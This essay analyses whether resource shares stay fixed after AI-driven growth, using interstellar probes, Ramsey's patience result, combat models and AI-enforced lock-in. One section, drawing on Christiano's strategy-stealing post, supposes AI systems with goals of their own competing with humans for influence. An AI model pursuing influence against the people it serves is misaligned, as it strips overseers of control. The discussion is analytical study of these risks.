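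The speed of light also limits how much a later ship can gain by travelling faster. Armstrong and Sandberg consider small probes that travel at 50, 80 or 99 per cent of the speed of light, depending on whether they slow down with fission, fusion or antimatter rockets. A fusion probe would take 12,500 years to reach a star 10,000 light years away and an antimatter probe about 10,100, so the fusion probe could leave more than two thousand years earlier and still arrive second. If a leader launched probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light six months before a rival, the rival could not overtake them within about 50 light years, even at almost the speed of light. If the leader's probes travelled at 80 per cent, the same rival could overtake them before they reached the nearest star.

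Stone argues that a leader that controlled the Sun's energy could interfere with anyone else's launches. Without such interference, the leader would have only a small advantage in reaching other galaxies if probes could be light. *Eternity in six hours* estimates that a complete Dyson swarm could power fusion probes to every galaxy they could reach, about 760 million of them, in six hours if each probe carried a 30-gram machine able to copy itself. A country with 1 per cent of the Sun's output could power the same launches in 25 days, so its probes would arrive at distant galaxies less than a month after the leader's if it began launching at the same time and they travelled at the same speed. If the machines had to weigh 500 tonnes, the country would need more than a million years, and the leader's larger share of energy would matter a great deal.

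## Whether shares stay fixed after growth ends

Once every country has the same technology, each produces in proportion to the energy and matter it holds. A leader that took 70 per cent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead keeps 70 per cent of output only as long as it keeps those resources. Even after growth ends, countries can sell resources, lose them in a war, give them away or split into rival states.

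### Saving and patience

In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that if some people are more patient than others, the most patient will eventually own all the capital.

The argument depends on the discount rate, the yearly return a person needs to put off consumption. Someone with a discount rate of 3 per cent saves when the interest rate is above 3 per cent and spends their capital when it is below. As savers build more machines, each new machine adds less output, so the interest rate falls until it equals the discount rate of the most patient household. By then it is below every other household's discount rate, so those households are all spending their capital. As Hayashi (2020) puts it, everyone but the most patient economically "perishes", whatever they earned or owned at the start.

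Hayashi credits Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) with confirming the conjecture for an economy that moves in discrete time steps. Mitra and Sorger (2013) confirmed it for continuous time, as in Ramsey's original model, and showed that the most patient household owns everything after a finite time. Households that lose their wealth in these models can still live on their wages, but owners of automated economies would have no wages to fall back on.

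Less patient owners can, however, keep some capital permanently if new people without any capital keep entering the economy, as Bouché and Pakhnin found in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*. But the population in their model grows forever, which fixed resources would eventually prevent.

All these models also let people build new capital. If countries have already claimed all resources and built everything worth building, they can save only by buying what someone else owns. The literature does not seem to cover this case, but a simple calculation suggests that Ramsey's result mostly survives. Suppose two countries own everything, and each spends a fixed fraction of its wealth every year, equal to its discount rate. The interest rate then lies between the two discount rates, so the patient country earns more than it spends and buys resources from the other.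 If W is wealth and ρ is the discount rate, then

W₁(t) / W₂(t) = (W₁(0) / W₂(0)) × e^((ρ₂ − ρ₁)t)

The table applies this to a leader that starts with 70 per cent of all resources and is slightly less patient than everyone else.

| Difference in discount rates | Leader falls to 50% | Leader falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 85 years | 540 years |
| 0.1 points | 850 years | 5,400 years |
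| 0.01 points | 8,500 years | 54,000 years |

These periods are short for an economy that might last millions of years. If the leader is more patient by one percentage point, its share rises from 70 to 99 per cent in about 375 years. The impatient side always spends only a fraction of what it has left, so its share never quite reaches zero, unlike in Mitra and Sorger's result.

The calculation requires a market in resources. If a country cannot sell its resources or borrow against them, it consumes what they produce each year, and shares stay fixed. Unlike households, countries also have governments that can forbid sales to foreigners, and voters who see their country selling off its resources can replace the government. Patience therefore affects shares strongly where owners trade freely and do not change their minds, but has little effect otherwise.

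### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) gives a more general reason to expect stable shares. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether humans who control 99 per cent of resources would keep that share if AI systems with goals of their own controlled the other 1 per cent. His assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent one.

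If so, Jessica Taylor's argument applies. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each holding as much as the AI and as good at acquiring influence. By symmetry, every group should do as well as the AI on average, so humans end up with 99 per cent.

This argument seems to apply well to countries with the same technology, but copying protects large holders better than small ones. A leader with 70 per cent of resources can divide them into seven parts and have each part copy a rival that holds 10 per cent, but the rival cannot copy what the leader does with all seven parts together. Christiano points out that a large coalition can also simply stop a minority instead of copying its strategy.

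Taylor's argument also requires that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Threats break this condition. In Christiano's example, a group with 1 per cent of resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the holders of the other 99 per cent have no equivalent threat. A less extreme threat can work between equals. Suppose two countries each hold half of all resources, and a war would destroy 40 per cent of the total and leave each with 30 per cent. If one country can bind itself to fight unless it gets 60 per cent, the other does better by accepting 40 per cent.

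Christiano lists 11 ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that humans might fail to build AI that pursues their goals, in which case they could not use AI to compete. The table lists several others that could matter between countries, adapted to that case in the middle column.

| Exception | What could happen between countries | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Values change over generations | A later government gives away what an earlier one took | The most important failure historically, but not a major worry |
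| Some values spread more easily | One side wins over the other's population | More important than physical vulnerability |
| Recklessness | One side takes risks that the other refuses | Probably not a big deal |
| Unequal coordination | One side acts as a unit while the other is divided | Probably not a big problem |
| Other priorities | One side invests in influence while the other consumes | A one-time advantage |

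The last exception resembles Ramsey's argument, but Christiano expects a much smaller effect. He estimates that if the AI spends everything on influencing the future and humans spend only a tenth, the AI ends up with about 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. In the calculation above, the impatient side loses almost everything because it decides afresh every year how much to spend and keeps selling. A country that instead put a tenth of its resources into a trust it could never touch would keep that tenth.

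Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to work with. In the comments, Wei Dai objects that people make mistakes, and an AI that defers to its users' judgement would act on those mistakes and lose ground to one that does not defer. Similarly, a government that insists on making its own decisions would be at a disadvantage against one that has handed them to its AI systems.

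### Conquest at equal technology

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. If technology favours defenders up to and at technological maturity, even weak countries could keep what they have, and the initial division of resources could last indefinitely. He thinks this is plausible if countries settle other star systems. But he notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone found a way to overcome them. At maturity, nobody would find a new way, so whichever side the final technology favoured would keep its advantage.

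Equal technology does not by itself favour defenders. In Lanchester's square law, a textbook model of combat, an army's strength is proportional to the quality of its units times the square of their number, because a larger army can concentrate its fire. If units can only fight one against one, strength is proportional to their number instead of its square. The table shows how effective each defending unit must be, as a multiple of an attacking unit's effectiveness, to hold off an attacker that commits everything. It assumes both sides turn their resources into weapons equally well.

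| Resources of attacker and defender | Fighting one against one | Concentrated fire |
|---|---|---|
| 55 and 45 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 70 and 30 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 90 and 10 | 9 | 81 |
| 99 and 1 | 99 | 9,801 |

If defenders have no advantage and both sides can concentrate their fire, an attacker with 70 units destroys a defender's 30 and loses fewer than seven. A modest defensive advantage is therefore enough to stabilise a world of near-equals, but a leader that held almost all resources could still conquer the rest. The smaller holders can deter it by joining forces only if their combined resources are large enough.

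A leader would also have to think that what survived a conquest was worth having. Solar collectors around the Sun would probably be thin and fragile, so an attack might destroy far more than it captured. The smaller side could wreck the leader's collectors too. This fragility would make conquest unattractive but make threats like those in Christiano's example more effective. MacAskill's case for defence-dominance concerns separate star systems and does not easily apply to rival owners around a single star.

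Between stars, the attacker has to bring its weapons and the means to slow down, while the defender can draw on the whole output of its star. But the defender's allies are years away. If a leader with 70 star systems attacks its rivals' systems one at a time, each defender may face the combined forces of 70 systems alone. To match them under the square law, the defender's units would have to be 4,900 times as effective as the attacker's. The defender might still hold out if only a tiny fraction of the attacking fleet could arrive in working order, but nobody knows enough about mature weapons to say.

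### Blocs that break up

A leader can also lose its dominance without losing any resources to outsiders. If a bloc with 70 per cent of the world's resources splits in half, each half has 35 per cent and the former laggards have 30.

Davidson raises a similar danger in his Forethought essay, where 51 of 100 equal people outgrow the other 49, and 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. But people who foresaw this might not want to join the first bloc.

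He offers four replies:

- People might accept the risk. Groups stage coups even though each coup makes the next one more likely.
- A shared ideology might hold the bloc together. Countries that united around democracy, for example, could reasonably expect that no similar cause would later divide them.
- Members might use AI to make a credible commitment never to split.
- If the bloc is a single country, its government could stop one half of the economy from breaking away to outgrow the other.

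Davidson finds the second and fourth replies the most convincing. The second looks weaker given MacAskill's examples of ideological purges. Hitler crushed opponents within his own party in the Night of the Long Knives, and Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people in 1936–38, many of them Communists. Liberal democracies have a better record, but a bloc that had just impoverished half the world might not remain very liberal. The fourth reply assumes that the government keeps control of its territory, but it could lose control in a coup or civil war.

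Limits on growth provide a further reply that Davidson does not mention. On his accelerating growth curve, a bloc of 51 has to grow about 2,400-fold, or about 11 doublings, to reach 99 per cent of output, and the next bloc of 26 has to do roughly the same again. Energy use can double about 13 times on Earth, which is enough for one such round, and about 44 times before it reaches the Sun's whole output, which is enough for about four. After growth ends, the 26 can no longer outgrow the 25. The 26 can refuse to trade with the 25, which makes both groups poorer but does not change who owns what, or they can take the 25's resources by force.

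The precedent is therefore most dangerous while growth is fast. After maturity, the danger is an ordinary split or civil war if the institutions that hold the bloc together don't last as long as its resources.

### Arrangements that AI enforces

No government has lasted for even a tiny fraction of the time a star shines. Leaders die, their successors want different things, and officials and soldiers disobey. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could remove these causes of change. MacAskill recaps their argument by imagining a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It would

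1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
2. give that AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to prevent anyone from building robots that do not;
3. store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack could destroy them all;
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions have kept its goals.

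The fourth step would be like asking Madison and Hamilton in person what they meant by the American constitution, instead of leaving the interpretation to the Supreme Court. MacAskill adds that a country could fix its own institutions in this way without ruling the world, and they could last indefinitely if it also kept its share of global power. AI-enforced treaties between countries could be just as durable.

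He describes other ways to prevent change. Rulers might live forever, or design citizens who would never want to rebel. If Stalin had been able to copy his own mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself.

A government would not need all these tools at first. MacAskill suggests that rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". How long they last depends on how quickly their risk of failure falls. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of failing in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the regime has about a one in six chance of surviving 17 periods, or 1.3 million years, and will almost certainly fail eventually. If the risk also halves with each period, the regime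 has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it fairly likely that events this century will have extremely persistent effects. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his own argument for the importance of this century, and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". That treatment had already drawn criticism on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. The later *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but its first step still requires someone to give an AGI exactly the intended goal, and a mistake there would be just as permanent as a success.

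The fourth step has a related problem because the original AGI may have no good answer to questions about kinds of minds, property or conflict that did not exist when the founders trained it. It can predict what they would have thought only about questions they understood. The constitution may become unworkable if the AGI cannot revise its interpretation, but allowing revisions means the constitution can drift.

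Permanent institutions might not keep shares fixed either. A constitution that protected property and free trade forever would also protect the patient country's right to buy out the impatient one. The rules would have to forbid or reverse transfers to keep shares fixed.

### Whether owners may sell

A dispute in 2026 was about this choice. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that its writers present as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space, which they can trade for assets on Earth. People who were rich before AGI can therefore buy other people's galaxies, and the resulting inequality is permanent, although even the poorest are rich by today's standards.

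One critic of the epilogue objects that this inequality matters even among the rich, because resources could buy more years of life almost without limit. Someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The critic compares tradable claims to the vouchers Russians received when the state sold its companies after the Soviet collapse. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few owners gained control of the companies within a decade.

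The critic proposes a ban on selling, leasing or borrowing against claims to space. This would stop the process Ramsey described, because patient buyers could no longer acquire other people's claims. But the ban favours equality only if the original division was fairly equal. If it applied to countries and one had already taken 70 per cent of everything, the ban would protect that country's lead, whereas free trade would let more patient laggards buy some of its share.

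The critic's other proposal avoids this problem by leaving most resources unclaimed. For now, governments would divide only the resources within 1,000 light years, and each further shell of 1,000 light years would go to the winners of a later contest or civic process. If resources were spread evenly through space, the first division would cover only a thousandth of what lies within 10,000 light years. *AI 2040* itself raises a similar idea, in which 10 per cent of resources are available now, another 10 per cent in a century and another 10 per cent in a millennium. One commenter points out that later rounds would need protection from people who copied themselves to claim more shares. They would also need protection from a leader strong enough to ignore the rules. Some people doubt that property rights in any form would survive the arrival of superintelligence.

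LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic about existing institutions. It compares longtermists, who worry about the very long-run future, to Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but wrongly concluded that it was heading for a crisis. Wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower, and more people have political power. LawAI gives much of the credit to liberal institutions, which helped produce industrial growth and then steered countries away from its worst outcomes.

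This is a good reason not to assume that today's trends will continue, but it applies better within countries than between them. British workers could vote for governments that taxed British factory owners, but Malians could not, and Mali fell much further behind Britain over roughly the same period. If one country took most of the solar system, its citizens might well persuade it to share the proceeds with them. People elsewhere would need a treaty that the leading country had accepted while they could still bargain, or would have to rely on its later generosity.
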